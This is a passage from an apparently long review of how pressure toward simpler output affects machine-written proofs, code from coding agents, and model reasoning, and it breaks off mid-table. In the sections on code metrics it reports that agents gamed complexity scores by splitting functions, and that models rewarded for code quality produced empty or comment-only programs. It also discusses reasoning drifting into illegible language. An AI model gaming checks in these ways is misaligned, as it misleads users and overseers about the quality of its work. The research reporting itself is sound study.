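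Mathematicians had a different complaint about the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released in October 2026. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, no fast algorithm can improve even slightly on the standard approximation unless P = NP. Aaronson quotes the first reaction of his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She said it read like something by "someone who's on psychedelics", with much left unclear and a lot of earlier work name-dropped without enough discussion.

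A length penalty would not address that complaint and might make the problem worse. Naming an earlier result takes a few words, but explaining why it applies takes a paragraph, so a model penalized for length would keep the name and drop the explanation.

Rewriting seems to have made at least one proof easier to read. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon account, quotes a writer who found most of OpenAI's papers hard to read even for experts. The writer mentions that someone got a better-written version of the Unique Games proof by asking Claude for one, and wonders why OpenAI had not done the same. If the new version is as good as the writer suggests, at least some of the difficulty was gratuitous, and removing it took little more than a request.

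Lean code still certifies the theorem after a proof is rewritten in ordinary prose, but no program checks the new explanation for errors. Such errors do occur in machine-written mathematics. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) counts 722 papers in OpenAI's release, where Aaronson counted 372 results, and reports that only about 45 per cent came with any Lean code. By then the release had lost three papers to a sign error, and none of them had a Lean version.

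## Simpler code from coding agents

Unlike a Lean proof, a program usually has only tests to check it, and people expect to keep changing it after it works. Simpler code should therefore be as correct as the original and at least as easy to extend. So far researchers have measured correctness much better than ease of change.

### One function under four measures

This Python function prices letters and parcels by weight, with a maximum of 20.

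```
def price(kind, weight):
    if kind == "letter":
        cost = 1 + 2 * weight
        if cost > 20:
            cost = 20
        return cost
    if kind == "parcel":
        cost = 4 + 3 * weight
        if cost > 20:
            cost = 20
        return cost
    return None
```

It contains 54 tokens, counting each name, number, string and symbol. Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976, is the number of branch points in a function plus one, so the four `if` statements give 5. Duplication is the share of lines that have a copy elsewhere. The three lines that apply the maximum appear twice, so 6 of the 12 lines count as duplicated.

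Description length under a language model is the reader-relative length from earlier, the sum of log₂ 1/p over the tokens. Suppose a new token takes 2 bits on average, and a token in the second copy of the three lines takes 0.2 bits because the first copy is already in the model's context. The 44 new tokens and 10 copied ones then total 90 bits.

One possible rewrite only moves the letter and parcel calculations into two separate functions. Another stores the prices as data.

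```
RATES = {"letter": (1, 2), "parcel": (4, 3)}

def price(kind, weight):
    if kind not in RATES:
        return None
    base, rate = RATES[kind]
    return min(base + rate * weight, 20)
```

| Version | Tokens | Highest cyclomatic complexity | Duplicated lines | Description length (assumed bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54 | 5 | 50% | 90 |
| Split into three functions | 76 | 3 | 38% | 134 |
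| Prices as data | 54 | 2 | 0% | 108 |

Most programmers would probably choose the last version, because adding a third kind of delivery takes one new entry. That version also scores best on cyclomatic complexity and duplication. It has the same token count as the original, and on these assumptions the original has a shorter description length, because a language model can easily predict copied lines. The split version scores better than the original on two measures, although it still has every branch and every copied line.

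Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving AI-written code and reported that researchers have questioned the validity of every common quality measure. In a comparison of 787,562 pairs of human-written and AI-written functions, complexity metrics added little information beyond the functions' size. A related metric that gives extra weight to nesting tracks how long people take to understand code, but the evidence is mixed on whether it tracks how well they understand it. Readability scores from language models may be no better. In one test on Python code, they had a correlation of only 0.02 with human ratings.

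### How code changes as agents extend it

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when coding agents build on their own work. The benchmark has 36 problems, divided into 196 stages. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files, and later has to make it handle other languages, match code by structure and apply fixes. At each stage the agent sees the new specification and its own earlier code, but not the tests or its previous conversation. If it chose a poor design at the start, it has to either keep working with that design or replace it.

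Two scores track the quality of the code. Erosion measures how far complexity has gathered in a few large functions. Each function f gets a mass,

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

where CC is cyclomatic complexity and SLOC is the number of lines of code. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions whose complexity exceeds 10. Suppose a program has one 100-line function of complexity 20, which has a mass of 200, and ten 25-line functions of complexity 4, each with a mass of 20. Its erosion is 0.5. Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns, such as a variable that the program uses only once.

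Erosion rose in 77 per cent of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5 per cent. Erosion averaged 0.68 and verbosity 0.44, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 in the current versions of 473 open-source Python projects. The agents' erosion rose by 0.026 per stage, about five times the median rise between sampled versions of the human projects, and their verbosity rose by 0.014, nearly seven times the human median. These rates are only roughly comparable, because every stage of the benchmark adds features, while the human figures come from up to 30 commits spread across a project's history.

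Some of the growth was plainly gratuitous. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version used a standard library to read the user's options. The last version read seven options by hand, with two nearly identical branches for each, and the agent never wrote a shared helper.

More capable models seem to write cleaner code without being asked to. Among thirteen models that Kadam tested in 2026, those that solved more repository-level programming tasks had much lower erosion on SlopCodeBench (correlation −0.97).

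It is less clear that erosion harms the agents' later work. Orlanski and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.018) between erosion and the pass rate at the next stage. Line count was more closely related to both that pass rate (−0.212) and the cost of the next stage. Eight stages may be too few for bad structure to do much damage.

### Asking for cleaner code

The easiest way to push agents toward simpler code is to ask for it in the prompt. Orlanski and colleagues prompted agents to avoid oversized functions, unusual defensive checks, heavy nesting and similar faults. On three GPT models, this lowered average erosion by 34 to 58 per cent. But the code still got worse from stage to stage at about the same rate, except with GPT 5.4, whose code improved.

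The quality prompt also seemed to reduce correctness somewhat. GPT 5.5 passed every test at 29 of the 196 stages with the plain prompt and at 18 with the quality prompt. GPT 5.4 lost three stages and GPT 5.3 Codex lost none. A second prompt, which asked for a plan first and refactoring afterwards, lowered the share of fully correct stages by 3.6 percentage points on average, although slightly more stages passed the core tests. One possible reason is that both prompts discouraged extra defensive checks, some of which may have handled cases in the hidden tests. But each result comes from a single run, so chance may explain part of the loss.

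In Kadam's experiments, selecting the best of several programs worked better than telling the model to write good code. With a single attempt per task, that instruction increased the number of maintainability problems that automatic checkers found, on all four models in the main experiment. The selection method applied a constrained penalty to finished outputs: it generated four programs, discarded those that failed the public tests and kept the one with the fewest warnings. This removed 6 to 8 maintainability problems per thousand lines, from a starting level of 21 to 29.

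Kadam then compared this kind of selection with 66 published techniques for improving readability, speed or security. Only one technique beat selection on the technique's main target by more than the margin of error, about as many as chance would produce. Much of the benefit that earlier studies reported may therefore have come from giving the model more attempts.

### Selecting by description length

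Librarian, a system by Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, also selects among several attempts, but by description length. It takes a collection of programs that solve different problems and rewrites them around a shared library. If L is the library and ρ′₁, ρ′₂ and so on are the rewritten programs, it looks for the version with the lowest value of

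log₂ 1/p(L) + Σₙ log₂ 1/p(ρ′ₙ | L)

where p is the probability under a language model. If any rewritten program passes fewer tests than the original did, the score is infinite. This is again a constrained penalty, with the threshold set at the quality of the existing code. As with a lemma in a proof, a shared function adds its full length only once. Kovačič and colleagues did not simply minimise tokens, because they wanted to avoid the unreadable results of code golf.

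They tested the system on MiniCode, their own benchmark, using solutions to programming competition problems. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote eight versions of each group of three programs, and a smaller model scored them. The chosen versions had 0.53 times the original description length and 0.66 times the tokens. The pass rate rose by 6.33 percentage points, to 90.67 per cent, so some rewrites also fixed bugs. The rate could not have fallen, because the system kept the original whenever no rewrite passed as many tests. About 38 per cent of the library functions were used by only one program rather than shared.

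Minimising description length also reduced token count and cyclomatic complexity, but minimising either of those did not reliably reduce description length. To see which measure best matched human preferences, Kovačič and colleagues had four judges choose the better of two rewrites for each of 19 problems, without knowing the scores. Description length matched best, and token count was also a reasonable guide.

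This is weak evidence, because the sample was small and the judges had co-written the paper. They also followed written criteria, under which reusable functions came first and short main programs were not enough reason to prefer a version. The result is better evidence of how well description length detects reusable design than of how easily a newcomer could follow the code.

Some evidence suggests that the libraries were useful on new tasks. GPT-3.5 solved 69.9 per cent of a set of simple drawing problems with a library that the new method selected, compared with 49.3 per cent with one from an earlier method. On problems about dates, the figures were 94.7 and 90.2 per cent. But the new method considered five candidate libraries at a time, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

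Without a description-length objective, agents often made the code worse. Kovačič and colleagues asked Claude Code to plan and carry out the same kind of rewrite on collections of whole software projects. The description length grew to between 2.5 and 9.1 times the original in five collections of small projects, and to between 1.2 and 1.8 times in seven collections of large ones. Sometimes the agent wrote a library and imported it, then wrote the same functions again instead of calling them. Kovačič and colleagues suspect that some agents were rewarded in training only for correctness, which would give them no reason to change code that already passed its tests.

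### Whether simplicity pressure costs correctness

*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, November 2026) is the most direct test, covering four models on three benchmarks. After each turn in which an agent changed code, a tool measured the changed functions and added a short report to the agent's context. The complexity report listed every function whose cyclomatic complexity exceeded a limit of 6, with an instruction to bring it under the limit. A coverage report listed new or edited lines that the agent's own tests did not run. Each agent received one report, both, or neither.

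Another group got reminders just as often, with the same general advice about readable code but no measurements. On SlopCodeBench, the reminder alone lowered erosion by 0.383 for Claude Haiku 5.5, and adding the complexity report lowered it by only another 0.045. Without this control group, the whole drop would have looked like an effect of the measurements.

The table shows the results on SlopCodeBench. Changes are relative to the reminder group, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets. Correctness is the percentage of hidden tests that the final program passed.

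| Model | Erosion with reminder only | Change in erosion, complexity report | Change in correctness, complexity report | Change in correctness, both reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.430 | −0.428 | +1.9 (−0.7 to +4.5) | −2.4 (−6.1 to +1.2) |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.530 | −0.529 | −1.4 (−4.2 to +1.4) | 0.0 (−3.1 to +3.2) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.046 | −0.045 | +1.5 (−6.1 to +9.1) | −5.8 (−15.9 to +4.3) |
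| GPT-6 Luna | 0.696 | −0.692 | 0.0 (−2.8 to +2.8) | −2.8 (−6.3 to +0.8) |

The complexity report removed nearly all the remaining erosion on every model. Chapados and colleagues found no detectable change in correctness for any model on any of the three benchmarks. On Commit0, where agents rebuild Python libraries from their specifications, the complexity report lowered erosion by between 0.070 and 0.266. On SWE-EVO, where agents update existing projects to the next release, most of the code was already there, so erosion changed very little and clearly fell for only two of the four models.

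"No detectable change" doesn't rule out a loss. With both reports, the lower end of Haiku's interval is −15.9 points on SlopCodeBench and −10.2 on Commit0. On SWE-EVO, GLM's interval runs from −31.2 to +34.1, so wide that we can conclude almost nothing from it. On each benchmark, at least one model's interval includes a loss of six points or more.

Two further analyses suggest that the combined reports did lower performance on SlopCodeBench. A statistical model of all four agents' test results combined gave an odds ratio of 0.82 for passing a test, with an interval from 0.70 to 0.96. At that ratio, a 75 per cent chance of passing would fall to about 71 per cent. When Chapados and colleagues scored runs with no usable result as zero, the average change went from −1.7 points to −4.0, and the interval no longer included zero.

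This loss is hard to attribute to simplicity pressure because it appeared when agents got both reports. The complexity report alone changed the pass rate on SlopCodeBench by an average of +0.3 points (interval −1.2 to +1.8), and the coverage report alone changed it by +0.1. The two sets of requests together may have distracted the agents or used up too much of their fixed budget, but we can't tell from this study.

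These comparisons also leave out any harm from the reminder, which was itself a request for simpler code. Agents that got the reminder had a test pass rate 1.4 points lower on SlopCodeBench and 0.2 points higher on Commit0 than agents that got no message, and both intervals include zero. Overall, the evidence suggests that agents can make their code much less eroded with little or no loss of correctness. A loss of a few points remains possible, and Haiku could have lost more.

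### Splitting functions and gaming the score

An agent can lower erosion without simplifying the logic. In the earlier example, it could split the 100-line function of complexity 20 into four functions of complexity 6 or less. Erosion would drop from 0.5 to zero, but every branch would remain.

Chapados and colleagues checked for this by measuring erosion again, counting each function that had only one caller as part of that caller. For DeepSeek, GLM and Luna on SlopCodeBench, only 8 to 18 per cent of the improvement remained. Luna's drop in erosion, for example, shrank from 0.692 to 0.063. On Commit0, between 3 and 46 per cent remained, depending on the model and the reports it received. Most of the measured gain therefore came from splitting functions. The check is rough, since it also undid sensible splits in the reminder group's code and in the original libraries.

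Splitting a function can help a reader if the parts have clear names and separate jobs. Chapados and colleagues looked at the 20 largest falls in erosion from DeepSeek and GLM, and judged that 17 had divided the code into named, separately testable concepts. Some logic also disappeared on SlopCodeBench, where the total number of branches fell by 14 to 21 per cent for DeepSeek, GLM and Luna. On Commit0 the total barely changed for DeepSeek and GLM, so those agents mostly moved complexity to other parts of the code instead of removing it.

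Training on such a score could have worse effects, because a model would have many chances to find whatever raises it. Kadam describes practically empty output that received a perfect maintainability score. In another case, researchers rewarded a model only for code quality, and it learned to write empty programs or nothing but comments. At the extreme, a penalty with no quality threshold produces an empty program.

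Requiring the code to pass tests prevents that collapse, but it doesn't make the score a good measure. Kadam trained two versions of Google's Gemma 4 with a reward for passing tests and producing no checker warnings. With selection from four attempts per task, the trained models' code had about a third fewer maintainability problems per thousand lines than the original models' code had with the same selection. But the trained models had mainly learned to avoid the warnings, and their code showed no clear improvement on a measure of complexity that the reward did not use.

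The effect of this training on correctness depended on the test. On HumanEval+, an old benchmark that may have been in the models' training data, one model scored 5.7 points lower after this training and the other scored 6.5 points higher. On problems from programming contests held after the models' training data ended, neither score changed by more than the margin of error, but that margin was about six points, which is too wide to rule out a modest loss.

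### Purpose that the code does not contain

In *Why LLMs can't make your code simpler*, Alvarez Vecino (2026) argues that even a better metric could not determine whether code is simple. Alvarez Vecino, who works at the AI company Answer.AI, used to expect that developers would fix bloated code by adding a complexity penalty to training. An essay by the computer scientist Peter Naur changed that view. Naur held that a program is a theory in the minds of the people who build it, covering what the program is for, why it has its present form and which changes would suit it. Code and documents record only part of this theory, so any measure of the code leaves out information needed to judge its simplicity.

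One example is a program that calls models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. The first version has a separate class for each company, with two of the three steps duplicated. The second merges them into one class, which is shorter and scores better on the usual metrics. But the team may expect to drop Anthropic next month, which no one could tell from the code alone. In that case, the separate classes are more convenient, because someone can simply delete one of them.

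A metric can also miss complexity in someone else's code. Instead of writing either version, an agent could import LiteLLM, a library that connects to more than 165 providers. The agent's own code would be very short, but there would be over 1.2 million lines of Python between the user and the model. That may be a good tradeoff until somebody has to find a bug in the library.

The first example shows that quality includes how easily the program can be adapted to likely changes. Once the team tells the agent about its plan, the separate classes are better by that standard, and there would be a reason to keep them under a constrained penalty. Alvarez Vecino accepts that such context may improve a model's choices and that metrics may help a little, but doubts that written notes can ever convey all of a team's experience and judgment.

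The experiments suggest that much simplification doesn't depend on private knowledge, such as a company's plans. Anyone can see that seven options do not need fourteen nearly identical branches. Chapados and colleagues gave agents a list of complex functions and some general advice, which included moving separate jobs into clearly named functions. The agents reorganised the code without a clear loss of correctness and, judging by the 20 cases inspected, mostly divided it into sensible parts. Neither the agents nor the four judges who compared the results knew of any future plans, and the judges tended to prefer the rewrites with shorter descriptions.

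But these experiments don't test the choices Alvarez Vecino has in mind. No one had to maintain the code for a real organisation, and the judges had to guess which functions would be reusable. Chapados and colleagues call for a new benchmark with long sequences of change requests, to compare how correctly and efficiently agents can modify code written with and without feedback. They also point out that current ideas of clean code come from human programmers and may not suit a model that reads code through a context window.

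Alvarez Vecino's other example is harder to answer. Answer.AI had planned to charge customers through both monthly subscriptions and extra credits. After days of discussion, the team dropped subscriptions and was left with about 300 lines of payment code. Much of the simplification came from changing what the system had to do. An agent with fixed requirements could not have made that change, and one allowed to drop requirements might drop some that people need.

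After the launch, the team discovered that its automatic payments did not work with Indian cards. A language model suggested bringing back the subscription service, which handles them. The team instead decided to have Indian customers pay manually. The extra code was necessary for automatic Indian payments, but the company accepted a lower level of quality without them. A business that depended on Indian sales could reasonably have chosen the extra code, and measuring the code would not have shown either choice to be wrong.

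## Shorter reasoning: when tokens are padding and when they are computation

Most current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering a hard question, and it can run to thousands of tokens. A length penalty affects this text differently from a finished proof or program, because the author of a finished proof has already done the thinking behind any line an editor cuts, while a model that leaves a line out of its reasoning may skip that part of the computation.

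Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that a model can do only a limited amount of computation in a single step. To get further, it writes down an intermediate result, which becomes part of the input for the next step. If a model is multiplying two long numbers, for example, later steps need the partial products, but they probably don't need a sentence like "Let me read the question again". A length penalty penalizes each token equally in both cases.

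Short reasoning is provably not enough for some problems. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) studies a simplified model that, at each step, has only a short summary of the earlier part of its input and can look back at only a few of its tokens. Suppose the model must decide whether a string contains more 1s than 0s. If its reasoning is much shorter than the string, it leaves most of the string unexamined. Two strings with different beginnings can then look identical to the model at every step. With some shared ending, the two have different correct answers, so the model must get one wrong. The number of reasoning tokens must therefore grow at least in proportion to the length of the string. The paper proves similar bounds for finding three matching numbers in a list and for deciding whether a path connects two points in a network.

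Like Haken's bound for resolution proofs, these results show that length is necessary by assuming limits on what the writer can do. They give a rate of growth, not a number of tokens, and a real model may be able to take in far more at each step than they assume. A developer therefore cannot use them to judge whether 5,000 tokens is too many for a particular question.

### How training makes reasoning longer

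Some of the length comes from training with a reward model, a second model that scores answers in imitation of human preferences. Kadam cites Singhal and colleagues, who found that longer responses accounted for most of the improvement in reward during such training. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) reports a similar problem in training on general questions. Without a length penalty, the model's final answers grew rapidly while its reasoning stayed about the same length. With a penalty, both grew moderately.

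Another source is a detail of GRPO, an algorithm that many developers use to train reasoning models. The model answers each question several times, and GRPO makes the tokens of answers with rewards above the group's average more likely and those of answers below it less likely. The original version divides each answer's share of this adjustment by the answer's length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that this penalizes each token less in a long wrong answer than in a short one. If a wrong answer has a total adjustment of −1, each token gets −0.001 when the answer has 1,000 tokens, but only −0.0001 when it has 10,000. The division also reinforces short correct answers more strongly than long ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same flaw in several open-source versions of PPO, an older algorithm.

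*Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that harder training questions should make this worse, because the model gets more of them wrong. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that researchers often take growing length as a sign that a model is learning to reason, when much of the growth comes from longer wrong answers.

The flaw's effect on length in practice is less clear. In a small test on 100 school-level problems, *R²PO* (2026) found that GRPO lengthened wrong answers from 281 to 295 tokens on average, while correct ones stayed at 212. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect in GRPO is minor because correct and wrong answers roughly balance. In GSPO, a related algorithm, correct answers dominate the updates, and the same division by length makes responses shorter. Correcting the formula removes an accidental incentive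 but does not show how much of the remaining reasoning a model needs.

### Putting length into the reward

The simplest length penalty for reasoning applies only to correct answers. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which ℓ is the length in tokens and γ is a small number:

R = 1 − γℓ if the answer is correct, and 0 if it is wrong

A wrong answer gains nothing by being short. But as with any single price for easy and hard tasks, a long enough correct answer earns less than a wrong one. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025) avoids this by comparing each correct answer with the model's other correct answers to the same question:

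R = 1 − α·σ((ℓ − μ)/s) if the answer is correct, and 0 if it is wrong

Here μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the correct answers' lengths, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. With α = 0.4, a correct answer of average length gets a reward of 0.8. A correct answer one standard deviation shorter gets about 0.89, and one a standard deviation longer gets about 0.71. A correct answer of any length gets a higher reward than a wrong one.

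The formula keeps favouring shorter answers, though, because those below the average length earn more however short the average becomes. It can also favour a less reliable method. Suppose a model always solves a question at average length, for a reward of 0.8. A much shorter method earns nearly 1 when it works, so at first its expected reward is higher as long as it works more than 80 per cent of the time.

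Other variants change when the penalty applies.

- **Fixed budget.** *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes a method that states a target length in the prompt and penalises the model for missing it. *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, describes a gentler version that penalises an answer only as it approaches the maximum length. Padding below that point is free.
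- **Difficulty.** A method called ALP, which Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, tested, ties the price per token to the model's success rate, as Feng and colleagues do. If the model makes eight attempts, a question it solves every time has eight times the price of one it solves once.
- **After the answer.** *Correct, Concise and Complete* penalises only the tokens that follow the first correct answer in the reasoning. This spares the working that led to the answer, but charges for any checking afterwards.

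### Token complexity

If each question had a known minimum response length, a developer could set the budget there. In *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, Lee, Che and Peng (2025) claim that such a minimum exists for each question and model, and call it the question's token complexity. They propose that a model solves the question if and only if its response has at least that many tokens, regardless of style.

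They tested the claim on three sets of 500 mathematics problems. Five models answered every question under 31 instructions, such as "use at most 10 words" or "respond in Chinese". The table shows some of GPT-4o's results on MMLU-Pro Math, a multiple-choice set that was the hardest of the three to answer without reasoning.

| Instruction | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only give the final answer | 10 | 42% |
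| Do not use proper grammar | 189 | 79% |
| Only use numbers or equations | 222 | 79% |
| Be concise | 415 | 80% |
| Think step by step | 586 | 81% |

About two-thirds of the tokens could be cut with a loss of only two points of accuracy. Most of the 31 instructions fell close to a single curve of accuracy against length, so the style of the reasoning seemed to matter much less than its length.

Lee and colleagues then looked for a token threshold for each question. On one problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right when an instruction led to a response of more than about 53 tokens and wrong when the response was shorter, with two exceptions. Across all models and problem sets, the best threshold for each question correctly sorted between 90 and 97 per cent of the responses into right and wrong.

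That figure somewhat overstates the support for the claim. Lee and colleagues chose each threshold after seeing the 31 results it had to fit. If a model solves a question under every instruction, or under none, some threshold fits the results perfectly, but the question provides no evidence about the effect of length. The fit was best on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, where the models were usually right.

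Token complexity is C*(q) for a particular model, where q is correctness and complexity is measured in tokens. On GSM8K, token complexity averaged 42 tokens for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 18 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the two were about equally accurate. Tokens that one model requires may therefore be gratuitous for another. The estimates come from prompting models with 31 different instructions, without further training, and Lee and colleagues accept that training might lower the estimates.

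If a model could use the minimum number of tokens on every question, it would save far more than any instruction did. GPT-4o would average 172 tokens instead of 635 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 24 instead of 266 on GSM8K. Across all the models, the possible reduction ranged from 2.6-fold to 11-fold, while the instruction "be concise" achieved at most 1.5-fold.

It is hard to tell in advance which questions are easy. One method asked the model to estimate how many tokens it would need and keep to that estimate. This method did slightly worse than telling the model to ignore grammar. The best results came from asking for an answer without reasoning, checking it with a perfect verifier, and allowing long reasoning only if the answer was wrong. That came close to the theoretical limit, but a perfect verifier is rarely available outside a test.

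### Working, checking and filler

Lee and colleagues' results suggest that length matters more than content, but their instructions changed both. A model limited to 10 words has to leave out steps. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) tried to hold the steps fixed. They sampled many answers from each of 25 models and paired answers that followed the same plan, with one at least 1.5 times as long as the other. Without the same-plan restriction, extra length can look harmful because models write more when they are having trouble with a problem. For one model, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.25.

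With the plan fixed, this link almost disappeared. On MATH-500, the longer answers of 13 independently trained reasoning models were 0.5 points less accurate on average, and the interval barely excluded zero. A family of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.9 points from longer answers. Some models without reasoning training gained more on GSM8K, including a Mistral model that gained 7.9 points. Wang and Reid then had another model label the function of the extra tokens, without telling it which answers were correct. Checking a result or substituting it back into the problem sometimes distinguished the longer answers that succeeded from those that failed, but restating and elaborating never did.

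The two studies are compatible if a model needs enough tokens to work through the steps but gains little from wordier versions of them. Wang and Reid's result also raises a doubt about penalising everything after the first correct answer, because a model would do much of its checking there.

As Wang and Reid recount, Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman showed in 2024 that meaningless filler tokens could also improve a model's performance on algorithmic tasks, although the model needed detailed supervision to learn to use them. Filler gives a model more positions at which to compute, but it doesn't record an intermediate result for later steps to use. Other researchers found that special pause tokens helped if models were trained with them from the start.

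Wang and Reid tested ordinary models that had no such training. They gave each model a problem and some written reasoning with every number blanked out, and asked for the answer. Wordier reasoning helped, but the same amount of filler gave none of that benefit. The benefit of filler therefore seems to depend on special training, and a developer cannot assume that meaningless tokens in an ordinary model's reasoning support hidden computation.

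### Easy problems and hard ones

Penalties during training can have larger effects than instructions, because the model learns new habits. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports a clear failure from training a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, with a penalty of 0.005 per token on correct and wrong answers alike. The table shows the change after 50 training steps on four sets of arithmetic problems.

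| Problems | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 41 | 18 | 97.8% | 83.9% | 14% |
| SVAMP | 40 | 17 | 64.3% | 54.3% | 16% |
| GSM8K | 78 | 29 | 53.9% | 35.6% | 34% |
| GSM-Hard | 97 | 40 | 15.3% | 8.1% | 47% |

Length fell by about 60 per cent on all four sets, but the model lost a much larger share of its correct answers on the sets that needed longer reasoning. Part of this difference may be because MultiArith and SVAMP resembled the model's earlier training data. The model's reasoning was terse from the start, so it had little padding to lose. Its average score on GSM8K under the training formula still rose from 0.15 to 0.21, because the reduction in tokens counted for more than the lost answers.

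Models that write thousands of tokens have more padding to cut. Nohara and colleagues trained three models with penalties of different kinds and strengths, and tested them on four sets of mathematics problems. They also trained one of the models on programming tasks. In many of these settings, accuracy rose with length up to a point and then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, the best penalised version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7 per cent with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the unpenalised version scored 19.5 per cent with over 12,000. However, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B did at least as well without a penalty as with the best one.

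Nohara and colleagues asked each question many times and recorded the most common answer. As responses got longer, the most common answer was correct on more questions, but individual attempts differed from it more often, which is why long responses did worse. Someone who asks once may therefore do best with medium-length reasoning, while someone who takes a vote among many attempts may benefit from longer reasoning. So whether the extra tokens are necessary can depend on whether the user takes one answer or a vote.

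On hard problems, the form of the penalty matters too. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compared ways of dividing a penalty among the steps of an answer. Penalizing every step by the same fixed amount badly reduced accuracy on AIME problems. Spreading a limited total penalty evenly over the steps preserved an average accuracy of 53.4 per cent with 4,676 tokens. Putting more of the penalty on the steps that contributed least reached the same accuracy with 3,486 tokens, so about a quarter of the tokens left by the even penalty were gratuitous by this test.

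A model can also keep its accuracy in mathematics and lose it elsewhere. *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, a research note by Luc Feron and a co-author, describes training Qwen3-4B on mathematics with Arora and Zanette's penalty at α = 0.4. A quick check on AIME 2025 found no loss of accuracy. The researchers then gave the model a text of about 2,500 tokens with one misspelt word and asked it to count the spelling errors. The original model, which usually recited the text word by word, was right in 94 of 100 attempts, compared with 84 of 100 for the penalised model. In half of its failures, the penalised model had judged whole paragraphs at once and found no errors. Chance could explain some of the difference between the two scores.

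This model found the error by reciting the text word by word, although the recitation looks like padding. When the researchers told the penalised model to work step by step, it went back to reciting, so training had changed the method it used by default without removing its ability to use the old one.

### Terser and stranger wording

Accuracy doesn't measure whether people can still read the shortened reasoning. Lee and colleagues' results give reason for concern, since GPT-4o lost almost no accuracy when it wrote ungrammatically. *ORION* (2025) deliberately went further, training models on 40,000 mathematics problems with reasoning in an extremely compressed symbolic notation called Mentalese.

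In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) tested whether a length penalty alone changes a model's wording. They trained a small Qwen model to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Each event had two correct wordings that differed by a few optional tokens, as in "she is sure that he left" and "she is sure he left". People use both and are more likely to keep "that" when what follows is hard to predict.

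Without a penalty, the model developed no consistent preference. With any penalty, it chose the short form almost every time, including over 98 per cent of the time in the two constructions with "that" used in training. It also dropped "that" in similar constructions absent from its training. Adding a standard term that keeps a model close to its original behaviour made the shift more gradual. The preference carried over less to unrelated constructions, appearing in only one of four, and only when that term was not used. Every sentence was still correct English, so the change could not affect the task's reward.

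The experiment used single sentences from a small model, and dropping "that" is a mild change. But Clark and colleagues think the same pressure, on a larger scale, may help explain why text from recent models is hard to read. All nine leading or near-leading models they studied used more rare word combinations than human writers did, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs that normally describe people or animals. Most also stacked more nouns in conversation. Among three versions of the open model Olmo, these habits were weakest in the version without further training and strongest in the reasoning version.

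That pattern fits their explanation but does not establish it, because nobody outside the companies knows which length penalties the leading models were trained with. The trend can also reverse, as it did when Claude Opus 5.5 scored better than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons. Clark and colleagues counted features that earlier experiments had linked to slow or difficult reading, but did not test readers on the new texts.

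### Reasoning that nobody can read

Reasoning can become strange even without a length penalty. Sullivan and Koller (2026) explain in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that when the reward depends only on the final answer, training puts no direct pressure on the words before it. They prove that such training allows a model's language to move any distance from human language, whereas training on written examples keeps it within a fixed limit. In one of their runs, a small model came to confuse the price of a dog with the price of grooming it.

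Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting this drift from what people would write limits the reward a model can reach, and conclude that making reasoning readable may reduce performance. The proof supports that conclusion less than it seems to, because it measures drift over the reasoning and the answer together. If people solve a certain problem 60 per cent of the time, a model that becomes ever more certain of the right answer moves ever further from what people would write, even if its reasoning remains perfectly clear. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but they reply that on problems people cannot solve, human-sounding reasoning that leads to a correct answer must have changed its meaning. However, a new argument can be correct and still use words in their ordinary sense. The theorem also doesn't show how much a given limit would reduce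 the reward.

Experiments suggest that discouraging a model from mixing languages in its reasoning sometimes reduces performance and sometimes doesn't. DeepSeek-R1-Zero switched between English and Chinese, and Sullivan and Koller report that penalising this made its reasoning more readable but reduced its performance. Magistral mixed English, Chinese and Russian. Its developers added a reward of 0.1 for keeping to one language, and saw the mixing almost disappear without a drop in performance.

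The best-known evidence that models need unreadable reasoning comes from a 2025 paper by Jose. It reported that several reasoning models wrote passages of apparent nonsense, and that removing these passages considerably lowered accuracy. For DeepSeek-R1, though, much of the nonsense seems to have come from a faulty installation. *r1 cot illegibility revisited* repeated the test on 100 graduate-level science questions, using Jose's code but a different company to host the model. Another model graded how illegible the reasoning was.

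| | Original host | New host |
|---|---|---|
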